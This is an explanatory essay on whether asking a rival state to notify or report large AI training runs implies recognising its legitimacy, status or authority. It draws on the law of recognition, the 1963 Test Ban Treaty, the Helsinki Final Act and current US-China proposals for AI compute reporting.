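# Whether asking a rival state to notify or report AI development implies recognising its legitimacy or authority

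## What could a request for notification be taken to recognise?

Rival states sometimes tell each other in advance about missile tests, troop exercises and other activity that could be mistaken for an attack. The practice dates mostly from the Cold War, and researchers and officials now propose versions of it for artificial intelligence. Secrecy aside, governments have at times resisted such exchanges because they feared that asking a rival for notice, or giving it, would mean accepting, for example, that the rival's regime is lawful or that the state asking has a right to an answer.

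In *Proving the Negative*, an article on what arms control can teach about AI, Daley (2026) describes a case he calls deliberately demanding. The United States and China agree to declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of computation, and not to carry out any such run undeclared or unmonitored. In the simplest part of this case, Washington asks Beijing for notice before a Chinese laboratory starts a very large run.

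An opponent in Washington could object that the request treats China as an equal at the frontier of AI and implies that China is entitled to carry out the training run. An opponent in Beijing could object that answering concedes Washington's right to ask, and that Washington will ask for inspectors next. Both objections are about recognition, since each opponent fears that the exchange will raise the other state's standing. If Beijing made the request, the same objections would arise in the opposite capitals.

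These two complaints are separate from Daley's main concern, which is spying. He worries that the information needed to check a run would also show a rival how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks lie. Perfect secrecy would remove that worry, but an official who thinks that reporting is itself a concession would still object.

Officials have openly voiced fear of oversight in AI. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026), head of the White House science and technology office, said that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI and advised other countries against joining efforts that amount to "a sacrifice of national self-determination". The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that Beijing has objected to measures that could stop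 it catching up with American developers. Before the September 2026 summit between the two presidents, Asia Times (2026) found Chinese state media and commentators predicting that Washington would tighten its controls on Chinese AI. This shows suspicion of Washington's motives more than of its authority, though suspicion of its motives can easily add to suspicion of its authority.

The fear that asking for notice would recognise the Chinese government or raise its rank comes from older military and diplomatic practice, and is harder to find in the AI debate. American critics of talks with China have mostly raised other objections. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that he doubted whether China could be trusted. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* warns that a partner may quit a treaty, or stay in it and cheat. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes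 critics who expect Beijing to use talks as cover for attacking export controls. In diplomacy, objections over recognition can be fierce. Ker-Lindsay (2015), in *Engagement without recognition*, recounts how Joe Biden, as US vice-president, visited northern Cyprus in 2014 to meet the leader of its self-proclaimed Turkish Cypriot state. Although Biden stressed that the visit did not imply recognition, several Greek Cypriot parties insisted that it had raised the standing of the breakaway administration.

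### The terms

In a notification, one state tells another state or an international body about an activity or incident. A declaration is a report of holdings or activities, such as a list of data centres, made on a schedule or under a rule. Daley's case falls between the two, since the notice concerns a single event but a standing rule would trigger it every time. A confidence-building measure is a step, often voluntary, by which rivals share information to reduce the risk of misjudgement, without limiting their forces. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 is an example. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes such measures from arms control because they lack enforcement and often verification, which makes them easy to abandon. In 2023, for example, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement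 on military transparency.

A training run is the computation that sets or adjusts an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI systems. The size of a training run is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one step of arithmetic. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a run must be reported, approved or stopped. Domestic rules already use such thresholds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites the EU's AI Act and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked. A government that makes its own companies report to it raises no question of recognition, but the question does arise when reports go to another state.

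The fullest draft of an international rule is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. It would require states to report training runs above 10²² FLOP before they start and obtain approval for them, and to ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips working at their full rated speed, about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second in total, would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in about two years. The upper threshold is low by present standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴.

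### Five things a request might recognise

People who say that a request "recognises" a rival can mean quite different things, and an answer to one meaning often misses the others.

| What might be recognised | Who would be recognised | Who would object | Military example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state | An entity whose statehood others dispute | An asker that withholds recognition, or the state that claims the territory | Washington signed a nuclear treaty that East Germany also joined, and stated that this did not recognise East Germany | Taiwan reports training runs to a body that states have set up |
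| A government | A regime that claims to speak for a state | An asker that thinks the regime unlawful, or a rival claimant | South Korea gives notice of an exercise to the North, when each has claimed to be Korea's only lawful government | A request for data-centre reports goes to a junta that the asker does not recognise (hypothetical) |
| A status | A state treated as holding a rank or role | An asker unwilling to grant the rank, or states left outside it | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) divides its parties into nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states | The US Treasury Secretary calls the United States and China the "No. 1" and "No. 2" AI powers |
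| The rightfulness of an activity | The state that carries it out | Anyone who wants the activity to stop | A 1974 US-Soviet treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons and left smaller ones lawful | A run below the ban is lawful if the state reports it and obtains approval |
| An authority to oversee | The asker, or an international body | The state that would have to report | In 1963 Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven | US and Chinese inspectors must approve a large run before it starts |

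Recognition of a state and recognition of a government are both legal matters. Whether contact amounts to recognition depends largely on what a state intends, which is why a non-recognition disclaimer (a statement that an act or agreement does not imply recognition) could work in the East German case. The form of the contact also matters. Ker-Lindsay observes that a letter addressed to the President of the Republic of Kosovo would signal recognition of Kosovo, whatever the letter was about. The names a notification uses for its sender and recipient may therefore matter more than the missile or training run it describes.

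The United States, China and Russia have long recognised one another as states and accepted one another's governments as the ones to deal with, so a request for notice among them would grant no new legal recognition. Legal recognition also does not imply approval of how a government rules. Washington deals with the government in Beijing every day and often condemns it. Among these three states, a request could still be taken to recognise status, legitimacy (whether others accept a regime or an activity as rightful) or authority.

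In the AI talks, American officials have granted China status with little visible reluctance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used the ranking in the table to explain why the two countries should be more open with each other. In May 2026 he had spoken of "two AI superpowers", according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*, which also reported that a Chinese spokesman described both countries as major powers in the field. Washington loses little by granting China this status, since it claims the same status for itself and ranks itself one place higher. Other states have more reason to object. Scher and colleagues would begin with an Executive Council of two members, the United States and China, each holding a veto, and they expect other powerful states to join only if it suits their interests.

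A government can grant a rival a rank without approving of its conduct. On 8 September 2026, The Straits Times reports, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models. Twelve days later, Bessent announced that Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents. He could rank China second in the world even though his government had called the work of leading Chinese companies theft.

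Whether a request for notice recognises a run as rightful is harder to settle, because the request presupposes that the run may go ahead. A government can ask for warning of a missile test and still condemn the test, and the same seems true of a bare request for notice of a run. This argument is weaker when a text lists which runs are lawful, because a state that signs it accepts every run it permits. Proposals differ widely on which runs to permit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, of which four give numbers. The ban begins at 10²⁴ FLOP in the strictest of these and at 10²⁷ in the two most permissive, a thousandfold difference. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be illegal under the draft by Scher and colleagues, but would need only a licence or monitoring under either of the permissive proposals.

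The less authority a state claims over a rival's AI development, the more it treats that development as rightful. A state that asks only for a few days' warning claims very little authority, and so treats the training run as the rival's own business. If it insists on approving each run, it claims a great deal of authority and denies that the rival may train as it pleases. Softening a request to calm Beijing therefore gives the critic in Washington more to object to, and stiffening it has the opposite effect, so no wording is likely to satisfy both.

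Legal recognition matters again with Taiwan and North Korea. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, but it makes most of the world's AI chips, so a reporting scheme could hardly leave it out. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States, although Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, so oversight is possible without recognition. South Korea and Japan do not recognise North Korea. A request for notice of its missile tests could seem to concede that it is both a state and a nuclear power.

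### Request, demand and agreed duty

How much authority a state claims by asking depends on how it asks. A request leaves the other state free to refuse and asserts no right to an answer. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes something similar, a regular exchange of information and research among technical experts in which neither side gives something up in return for action by the other. Either state could stop taking part without breaking a promise.

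A state that demands notification asserts that the other state owes it an answer, or attaches a penalty to silence. It claims an authority that rests only on its own word, so a proud government has the best reason to resist a demand, even when the information is harmless.

When a state agrees to notify another, the other gains a real right to notice, but that right comes from the reporting state's consent. In 1988, as the Federation of American Scientists recounts, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, giving the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. Each could hold the other to this duty, but neither became the other's supervisor, largely because the duty was reciprocal. China's foreign ministry has likewise described the AI dialogue as resting on respect,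 fairness and reciprocity, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Some such duties are only politically binding, meaning that governments have committed themselves but no one can enforce the commitment as a treaty.

Some duties are more demanding than others, even when states consent to them. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state must report the training code, the data and the expected number of FLOP, then wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, either of whom may refuse. The two powers would have agreed to this duty and would share it roughly equally, but it looks much more like a demand to a country that never signed, because the draft would deny non-parties the AI chips and manufacturing capacity that it places under supervision.

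It also matters who receives the report. Kratsios directed his rejection at international bodies. He had told a UN meeting in 2025 that Washington rejects their efforts to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", as Axios (2025) reported. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, was likewise "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but open to closer collaboration with other countries on technology and cyber issues, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Direct notification between governments is compatible with both positions, which helps to explain how the same administration could propose an incident channel to Beijing.

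A state may still suspect that a modest request will lead to larger ones, and some of the literature supports that suspicion. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) holds that self-reporting by AI developers does not replace external oversight. Brookings allows that the dialogue might extend to red lines and limits on releasing models once trust has grown. The suspicion should be weaker for requests about incidents than for requests about training runs. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from an American think tank, asks the two governments to agree on procedures for notifying each other of AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. A government whose hospitals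 or networks may suffer has an interest in being warned, and can ask for a warning without claiming any say over the other's laboratories. A request for notice of a training run is more intrusive because it concerns a rival's own industry before anything has gone wrong.

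## When does dealing with a state amount to recognising it in law?

Governments can grant legal recognition without announcing it. The Montevideo Convention of 1933 is a treaty among American states that lawyers still cite for its definition of a state. Under Article 7, recognition may be express or tacit, and tacit recognition results from "any act which implies the intention of recognizing the new state". An official who hesitates to ask an unrecognised rival for notice of AI development fears tacit recognition, now more often called implied recognition. The risk looks serious because Article 6 makes recognition irrevocable.

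Under Article 7, an act counts as recognition only if it implies an intention to recognise, so lawyers have argued over how much intention one can infer from conduct. Hersch Lauterpacht, a Cambridge professor, wanted to infer very little. In *Recognition of States in International Law*, Lauterpacht (1944) criticised the "artificialities" of implied recognition and argued that the law permits various forms of contact short of recognition. In his 1947 book, one of the standard works on the subject, he called recognition "primarily and essentially a matter of intention" (quoted in Ker-Lindsay). He also warned against "questionable inferences from conduct", especially when a state's general attitude shows that it means to withhold recognition.

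### Which acts imply the intention

Even so, lawyers accept that a few acts show an intention to recognise. In *The International Law of Recognition*, Chen (1951) examines British and American practice act by act, asking whether each act inherently involves an intention to enter into political relations. He cites Lauterpacht's book in support of his views on ambassadors, consuls, conferences and broad bilateral treaties.

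| Act | Does it imply recognition? | Case that Chen gives |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging ambassadors | Yes, with rare exceptions | Washington recognised Colombia this way in 1822 |
| Signing a broad and lasting bilateral treaty | Usually | Washington recognised Turkey's republican government by signing two treaties in 1923 |
| Signing a narrow or temporary bilateral agreement | Usually not | Britain agreed with Soviet Russia on exchanging prisoners in 1920, and did not count this as recognition |
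| Requesting or granting an exequatur, the host's formal permission for a consul to work | Usually | In 1937 Britain declined to seek exequaturs from Franco's authorities in Spain |
| Negotiating | No | Roosevelt held that his 1933 talks with the Soviet envoy Litvinov recognised nothing until they ended |
| Attending the same conference | No | American and Soviet delegates sat together at several conferences in the 1920s |
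| Joining the same multilateral treaty | Not on technical matters; on political ones it depends on the treaty's scope | Washington denied that the Kellogg Pact of 1928, which renounced war, recognised the Soviet government |

The rows on bilateral agreements matter most for notification, and they are also the least certain. What an agreement covers, and for how long, seems to count for more than its title. In 1865 Bismarck insisted on signing a protocol with Italy instead of a treaty, to avoid recognising it, yet the United States recognised the Soviet Union in 1933 through just an exchange of notes. Britain treated its 1921 trade agreement with Soviet Russia as recognition, but not the prisoner exchange a year earlier. But France and Hungary each made an agreement with the Soviet government in 1920 that contained something close to a promise of non-aggression, and neither thought it had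 recognised that government. Chen concedes that no well-defined rule separates important obligations from unimportant ones.

Lauterpacht and Chen both accepted that a government can make a narrow agreement with a state without recognising it, but they disagreed about why. Lauterpacht held that a new state has the full rights of statehood towards another state only once that state recognises it, which makes it odd that the two can conclude a treaty beforehand. He answered that a new state has whatever rights others concede to it, including the right to make one particular agreement. Chen thought this was hard to reconcile with the rest of Lauterpacht's theory. In his view, a state exists whether or not others recognise it, and recognition is an invitation to political relations, which a government can withhold while signing an agreement on something else.

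### How far governments go

In 2015, Ker-Lindsay studied how governments use this freedom, drawing mainly on Northern Cyprus and Kosovo, with some evidence from Abkhazia. Only Turkey recognises Northern Cyprus, while many states recognise Kosovo but Serbia does not. He concludes that "there cannot be accidental recognition". A government has not recognised a territory as long as it keeps insisting that it does not recognise it, and does not open an embassy or appoint an ambassador there.

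Of the cases in Ker-Lindsay's *Engaging with Contested States* (2013), Greece went furthest. In March 2013 its foreign minister received Kosovo's at the ministry in Athens, and the press release called the visitor Foreign Minister of Kosovo while repeating that Greece did not recognise Kosovo. Ker-Lindsay argues that the title mattered because provinces can have prime ministers and even presidents, but a foreign minister usually belongs to a sovereign state. Security contacts are closer to what notification would involve. Foreign officials generally avoid Turkish Cypriot ministers whose work falls within the competence of the recognised Cypriot government, but they do meet Turkish Cypriot officials about terrorism and organised crime, sometimes regularly. Ker-Lindsay bases this account partly on what a Turkish Cypriot official and a former British diplomat told him.

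His conclusion applies to third states, not to the state from which a territory has broken away, because others may take that state's behaviour as acceptance of the loss. Serbia would therefore need to be more careful than Greece when asking Kosovo to notify it of anything. A state that has already recognised a territory also cannot use the argument from intention to withdraw its recognition.

Multilateral meetings are also riskier than bilateral ones, because a seat among states can suggest statehood and can't be justified as part of a peace process. When Poland invited Kosovo to a summit in 2011, the presidents of Romania and Slovakia came only after being assured that there would be no flags or signed communiqué. Serbia and Kosovo later agreed that Kosovo's name would carry an asterisk at regional meetings, with a footnote that the name was "without prejudice to positions on status".

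Most of this evidence consists of governments describing their own conduct, and no court ruled on any of these meetings. It is good evidence of what other governments will accept, which is most of what a foreign ministry needs to know, but it does not show that contact has no political consequences. When Jack Straw, then Britain's foreign secretary, chose in 2006 to meet the Turkish Cypriot leader in the presidential palace in northern Nicosia, the Foreign Office described the building as the leader's office, but the president of Cyprus still refused to see Straw. Ker-Lindsay observed in 2013 that a government with little wish to deal with a contested state finds the legal risk of recognising it a convenient reason, or perhaps an excuse, to avoid contact.

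New Zealand's response to Kosovo challenges the view that only a declared intention matters. After Kosovo declared independence in 2008, Prime Minister Helen Clark said that her government would "neither recognize nor not recognize" it, and that its dealings with the territory's rulers would over time imply an answer. A government with that policy has not denied recognition, so observers can judge its position only by its conduct, and even a routine letter could matter. Few states have such a policy, and New Zealand gave it up in Kosovo's case in November 2009 by sending a letter of recognition. Ker-Lindsay suggests that the scrutiny of its every act may have pushed it to do so. Implied recognition is therefore a real possibility, but mainly for a government that chooses not to say whether it recognises the other side.

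### The test ban treaty of 1963

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, was a difficult case for the intention test. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union initialled it on 25 July and signed it in Moscow on 5 August, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. They wanted other states to join, but of the three, only the Soviet Union recognised East Germany.

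The treaty therefore had three depositaries, the governments that receive signatures and ratifications and inform the other parties of them. A state could join through Washington, London or Moscow, so East Germany could sign in Moscow without any American or British official accepting its signature. The depositaries still had to tell one another who had signed.

President Kennedy set out the American position at a press conference on 1 August, before there was any East German signature to report. He recalled that the United States had signed an agreement on Laos to which Communist China was also a party, and that it still did not recognise the government in Beijing. "This is a matter of intent," he said, and the United States did not intend to recognise the East German regime. He added that the treaty's text did not provide for recognition either. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told senators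 later that month that the East German authorities could not change their status by subscribing to the treaty. (Ker-Lindsay, who quotes Kennedy, once calls the agreement the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the press conference concerned the test ban.)

*Test-Ban Signing* (1963), in the Press, a New Zealand newspaper, reported that the Soviet Union had sent Britain a list of the states that had signed the test-ban treaty in Moscow, including East Germany. On 16 August Britain refused to accept the part of the notice about East Germany, which it did not recognise as a state.

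The law probably did not require Britain's refusal. If recognition depends on intention, a government does not recognise a state by receiving a list that names it. Chen had written that a depositary must receive the signatures of actual states even if it does not recognise them, and may probably turn away only a body with no semblance of statehood. The refusal made Britain's intention clearer, but it did not remove East Germany from the treaty. IAEA's *The Test Ban Treaty*, a later list of the states that had completed the formalities, includes both East and West Germany.

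West Germany had more to lose, because it claimed to be the only lawful German state. It hesitated for 11 days and then signed on 19 August in all three capitals, according to a Reuters dispatch, *W. Germany Signs Pact*. At the same time, it issued a declaration that it still refused to recognise East Germany.

In law, declarations of this kind are evidence of intention. A non-recognition disclaimer makes it hard to infer recognition from an ambiguous act, such as signing the same treaty as the other state, but it does not override an unambiguous one, such as sending an ambassador. The disclaimer also expresses only the position of the government that makes it, so East Germany remained free to present its signature as a diplomatic gain.

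A disclaimer of recognition is often legally unnecessary. The United States attached one to most of the multilateral treaties it signed alongside the unrecognised Soviet government. Chen considered these disclaimers superfluous where the treaty was not political. Washington admitted this several times and later stopped making them. A missing disclaimer therefore does not prove an intention to recognise, though leaving one out after years of including it might raise questions.

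### Recognising a government

A state survives a coup, but other states may then have to decide whether the new rulers can act for it. Lauterpacht thought refusing to recognise a government came close to refusing to recognise the state, since a state enjoys most of its rights through its government. He quotes a 1919 memorandum in which Robert Lansing, the American secretary of state, reasoned that Costa Rica's government did not legally exist for the United States. Lansing concluded that Costa Rica could not have been at war with Germany, although it had declared war, and that the United States could not sign the peace treaty with it.

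Mexico's foreign minister, Genaro Estrada, rejected the practice of recognising governments in 1930. He argued that judging whether a foreign government was lawful was insulting and interfered in another nation's affairs. Under the Estrada doctrine, Mexico would keep or withdraw its diplomats without judging a government's right to rule. Britain reached a similar position in 1980, when its foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, announced that it would continue to recognise states but would no longer formally recognise governments, partly because the public took recognition to mean approval. Britain would decide how to deal with a regime that had seized power based on whether it controlled the country and seemed likely to keep control.

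A state with such a policy never recognises governments, so it cannot recognise one by asking it for a report. But because it makes no announcement, its dealings are the only evidence of whom it treats as the government, and this strengthens the objection to asking. If Britain asked a junta for a list of the country's data centres, and wrote to it in the way it writes to any other government, observers could fairly conclude that Britain accepted the junta as the body able to answer for the state. They could not conclude that Britain thought the junta lawful or approved of it.

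### When states have a duty not to recognise

In some cases states have a legal duty to withhold recognition, and their intentions then matter less. The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia, which South Africa kept governing after the United Nations ended its right to do so. Milano recounts in *The doctrine(s) of non-recognition* that the Court held that other states must avoid dealings that could "imply a recognition" that South Africa's presence was legal. The dealings it named were treaties concerning Namibia, diplomatic and consular missions, and economic relations.

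The Court made an exception for the people living there. It held that non-recognition should not deprive them of the benefits of international cooperation, and that other states could not ignore acts such as the registration of births, deaths and marriages where doing so would harm only the inhabitants.

Lawyers disagree about how far the duty reaches. In the Namibia opinion, the duty followed from the finding that the situation was illegal. The International Law Commission, a UN body that drafts statements of international law, later tied it to serious breaches of peremptory norms, which are rules that no state may set aside, such as the ban on aggression. Milano notes that, on this narrower view, a secession without such a breach would create no duty. The scholar Stefan Talmon argues that the duty bars states from accepting an illegal situation as lawful but does not bar every dealing with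 those responsible. Milano answers that the Court, and the Commission in its commentary, also ruled out acts that imply such acceptance.

A disclaimer probably gives less protection here, because the duty applies to the dealing itself as well as to what a government says about it. Suppose Russia's reports under an AI agreement listed a data centre in Crimea, which it annexed in 2014. Another state could receive the list and object to that entry. Signing an agreement that defined Russian territory to include Crimea would be much harder to defend, even with a disclaimer. Although the Court did not consider notification, a warning that a missile might fall near Crimean towns would be easier to justify because it would benefit the people living there.

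### Applying the test to notification

If one government only asks another to warn it before a missile test or a large training run, the request implies no new legal recognition when the asker already recognises both the state and its government, as Washington does with Beijing. Japan does not recognise North Korea, so a request from Japan would have to be judged by the act itself and by what Japan intends. A request creates no treaty, embassy or continuing political relationship, and Chen found that even negotiating a treaty did not amount to recognition. Japan's known refusal to recognise North Korea also makes clear that it does not intend the request as recognition. Careless wording could still create doubt, so a cautious official would write to the authorities that control the missiles and leave out titles that suggest a sovereign government, with a disclaimer optional.

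A signed bilateral notification agreement needs more care because, like the broad treaties that do imply recognition, it may last indefinitely and concern security, a political subject. But it covers one narrow matter and need not involve diplomatic relations, so on balance it looks closer to the prisoner exchange of 1920 than to the trade agreement of 1921. Precedent does not settle whether such an agreement implies recognition, and the parties would do well to address this in the text. The two Koreas did so in 1991 by describing their relationship as something other than one between states. The parties should also decide how officials will deliver the notices. A telephone line between military headquarters raises few difficulties, but a permanent mission raises more because it can function as an embassy without being called one, as did the liaison offices that Washington and Beijing opened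 in the early 1970s, before the United States recognised the People's Republic.

A state might instead report to an international body, which cannot itself recognise anyone. *Some Thoughts About Recognition*, an article from the years when governments were divided over Communist China, maintains that the United Nations has no authority to recognise a state or a government, and Ker-Lindsay likewise holds that only states can recognise states. So a secretariat that files a report from an unrecognised government does not legally recognise it, and neither do the members who read the report. Membership matters more, because lawyers treat admission to an organisation of states as strong evidence of statehood, even though some members may go on refusing recognition. An AI reporting body could avoid this problem by accepting reports from anyone who operates large data centres, under neutral names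 and without giving the sender a seat or a vote. If it passed the reports on to its members, each could still refuse the notice, as Britain did in 1963, but would lose any useful information it contained.

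## How did Cold War Europe separate notice of military exercises from recognition?

In 1963, Britain refused a Soviet notice listing East Germany as a party to the test ban. Twelve years later, on 1 August 1975, the leaders of Britain and East Germany both signed the Helsinki Final Act, in which they promised to warn each other and 33 other states of large military exercises. The signatories were the United States, Canada and every European country except Albania. They had negotiated the Act since 1973 in the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). Most of it deals with frontiers, trade and human rights, and the section on notice of exercises is little more than a page long. That section caused little trouble over recognition, mainly because governments had settled the hardest recognition question elsewhere and argued about the rest under other headings.

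### What the Final Act asked for

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe's *Helsinki Final Act* (1975) required each state to notify all the others at least 21 days before a manoeuvre involving more than 25,000 troops. The notice had to state the manoeuvre's general purpose, the states involved, the type and number of forces, the area and the expected dates. States whose territory extended beyond Europe, chiefly the Soviet Union, had to report only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of their European frontiers. Notice of smaller exercises and of troop movements was optional. States were also to invite observers, but each host decided how many could come and what they could see.

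The signatories wrote that they "will notify", but also that the measure came from a political decision and "rests upon a voluntary basis". Darilek writes in *East–West Confidence-Building* that neither superpower really welcomed these measures. Neutral and non-aligned countries pressed for the measures because the two alliances had excluded them from separate talks on cutting forces in Central Europe. So worries about recognition probably did not drive the drafting, though several of the drafters' choices happened to address them.

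The Helsinki Final Act was not a treaty, so a government could sign it alongside a regime it rejected, or while rejecting an existing border, and still deny having made the kind of broad, lasting agreement from which lawyers infer recognition. Giving notice was voluntary, so no state gained a legal right to demand it, and the Act set up no body to check whether notices were accurate. These limits addressed fears of outside oversight but also made the measure weak.

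The equal participation of all 35 states did more than either of these to separate notice from recognition. Each state sent its notice to every other state, so none had to ask a rival for it. East Germany received the same notice of a NATO exercise as Malta or the Holy See, and could hardly present it as a special mark of respect. Washington had its own reasons to insist on equality. When Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov first proposed a European security treaty in 1954, he offered the United States only "observer" status, according to the historical note in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986). NATO later made full participation by the United States and Canada a condition of attending any conference.

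Equality had a price, however, since a seat on equal terms was exactly what East Germany wanted.

### East Germany

Walter Ulbricht, who led East Germany until 1971, insisted that West Germany recognise his state fully under international law. His diplomats came to doubt that a European conference would achieve this. In October 1970, planners in the East German foreign ministry concluded that normal relations between capitalist states and East Germany could not go on the agenda, as Bange and Kieninger show from the ministry's papers in *Negotiating one's own demise?*. West Germany had just accepted Europe's existing borders in a treaty with Moscow, and the planners thought a conference could add little to that.

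West Germany at first tried to delay the conference. Until the two German states had a treaty of their own, it treated other countries' recognition of East Germany as a hostile act. Hakkarainen, in *A State of Peace in Europe*, describes how this policy failed in the autumn of 1971. West German diplomats suggested that the two states should agree on the terms of their entry into the United Nations before the conference met. France objected strongly, and Bonn dropped the idea within weeks. On 26 September Chancellor Willy Brandt and a few ministers decided to raise no further reservations once the four occupying powers had completed their agreement on Berlin. They kept only the option of issuing a disclaimer about East Germany's participation later. Hakkarainen argues that the conference timetable now set the pace of the talks between the two German states, although Bonn had once hoped that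 the talks would set the timing of the conference.

The dates support his account. The two German states initialled their Basic Treaty on 8 November 1972, two weeks before preparatory talks for the conference opened near Helsinki, and signed it on 21 December. They agreed to deal with each other as equals and to exchange permanent missions instead of embassies, but West Germany still declined to treat East Germany as a foreign country. The United Nations admitted both on 18 September 1973, the day the conference began its main drafting work in Geneva. The United States opened diplomatic relations with East Germany a year later.

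Bange and Kieninger explain that Egon Bahr negotiated for the West German chancellery and Michael Kohl for East Germany's council of ministers, which let both sides handle their dispute over recognition. The choice of channel mattered because foreign ministries deal with foreign states. When the two foreign ministers first met, in July 1973, East Germany's Otto Winzer demanded that contacts run between their ministries, and West Germany's Walter Scheel replied by praising the existing channel. The two sides also disagreed over seating at the preparatory talks. The West Germans wanted places assigned by the French alphabet, with both states listed under "Germany", while the Soviet and East German delegations wanted the English alphabet, which would have separated the two German states. Most delegations had no stake in the matter, and the West Germans got their way.

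Bange and Kieninger credit the Final Act with bringing East Germany international recognition as the legitimate second German state. This seems fair as a judgement about prestige, since the East German leader Erich Honecker signed alongside an American president. But most of the legal recognition had come earlier, so by 1975 no Western government had to ask whether a notice about manoeuvres would amount to recognising East Germany. Helsinki is therefore a limited precedent. It shows that notification can follow once rivals have settled who is a state, which is roughly the position of Washington and Beijing today, but it is much weaker evidence about rivals who have not settled that question.

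### The fear of legitimising Soviet control

The Soviet Union had annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania during the Second World War, and the United States had never accepted the annexation. Many Americans with family ties to Eastern Europe feared that President Gerald Ford would accept it by signing the Helsinki Final Act, and would also approve Soviet control over Poland, Hungary and the other Soviet allies. Ford met some of them on 25 July 1975, the day before he left for Europe. In *Text of Remarks at a Meeting With Representatives of Americans* (Ford, 1975), he described their concern as the fear that American participation "amounts to tacit recognition" of the status quo. He noted that other critics thought the Act was meaningless because nobody could enforce it.

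Ford replied to the first group partly by agreeing with the second. He said the document was not a treaty and did not legally bind any state. The United States had never recognised the Soviet incorporation of the Baltic states and "is not doing so now". Kennedy had used the same argument from intention about East Germany in 1963. Ford also relied on the document's text. Its principle on territorial integrity covers military occupation and the acquisition of territory by force in breach of international law, and provides that "No such occupation or acquisition will be recognized as legal". The Warsaw Pact had also accepted that states could change their frontiers peacefully and by agreement, which Ford called a major concession.

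His reply answered the legal objection better than the political one. The critics also feared that people living under Soviet rule might conclude that the West had given up on them. The Act gave some grounds for this fear, because its signatories promised to regard all frontiers in Europe as inviolable and to respect each state's right to choose its political system, whether or not its people had chosen that system.

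Ford mentioned notice of manoeuvres only once, to point out that the summit should not be confused with the arms control talks. The critics he described were worried about borders and Soviet domination. Western doubts about the security part of the process lasted well beyond 1975, though. In *Lessons Learned from the Process towards CSBMs and Disarmament in Europe* (2019), Lars-Erik Lundin, a Swedish diplomat who worked on disarmament at the time, recalls that many Western governments remained lukewarm about it because they feared it would help to legitimise Soviet control over Eastern Europe. His account covers the security provisions as a whole and does not single out notification.

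The notification clauses covered manoeuvres on the territory of any participating state, so a Soviet notice of an exercise in Latvia would treat Latvia as Soviet territory. In September 1981 the Soviet army held a very large exercise, Zapad-81, partly in the Baltic region. Washington accused Moscow of leaving required details out of the notice, and continued to refuse to recognise the annexation of the Baltic states until they regained their independence in 1991. The United States evidently felt able to complain about omissions from a Soviet notice without accepting the Soviet claim to those states.

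Later events also weakened the charge that the Act would entrench Soviet rule. *Jerry, Don't Go*, a history of the American opposition, argues that the Act led to an international network that pressed governments to honour it, and inspired popular movements against the communist regimes. In Bange and Kieninger's view, the promises of freer movement for people and ideas eventually outweighed whatever the Act did to confirm the status quo. The OSCE, the conference's successor, is not the best judge of its own founding document, but its *Helsinki Final Act signed twenty years ago today* (1995) says the Act's principles are widely thought to have given impetus to democratic change.

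For more than a decade the evidence looked poor. At an October 1986 meeting of the American commission that monitored the Act, its chairman, Senator Alfonse D'Amato, welcomed the announced release of Yuri Orlov, founder of the Moscow Helsinki group, but counted 41 other monitors still in prison (Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, *Implementation of the Helsinki Accords*, 1986). Campaigners still invoked the Act. *Giving Real Life to Helsinki Accords*, a draft from about 1986, argues that Europe had considerably less security and cooperation than in 1975. The historian Hélène Carrère d'Encausse was sceptical in her 1989 foreword to the book now published in English as Ghebali (2021), *The Diplomacy of Détente*. She allowed that human rights had once given dissidents protection, or perhaps a rallying cry, but pointed out that the Soviet constitution of 1977 put the communist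 definition of those rights above any international one.

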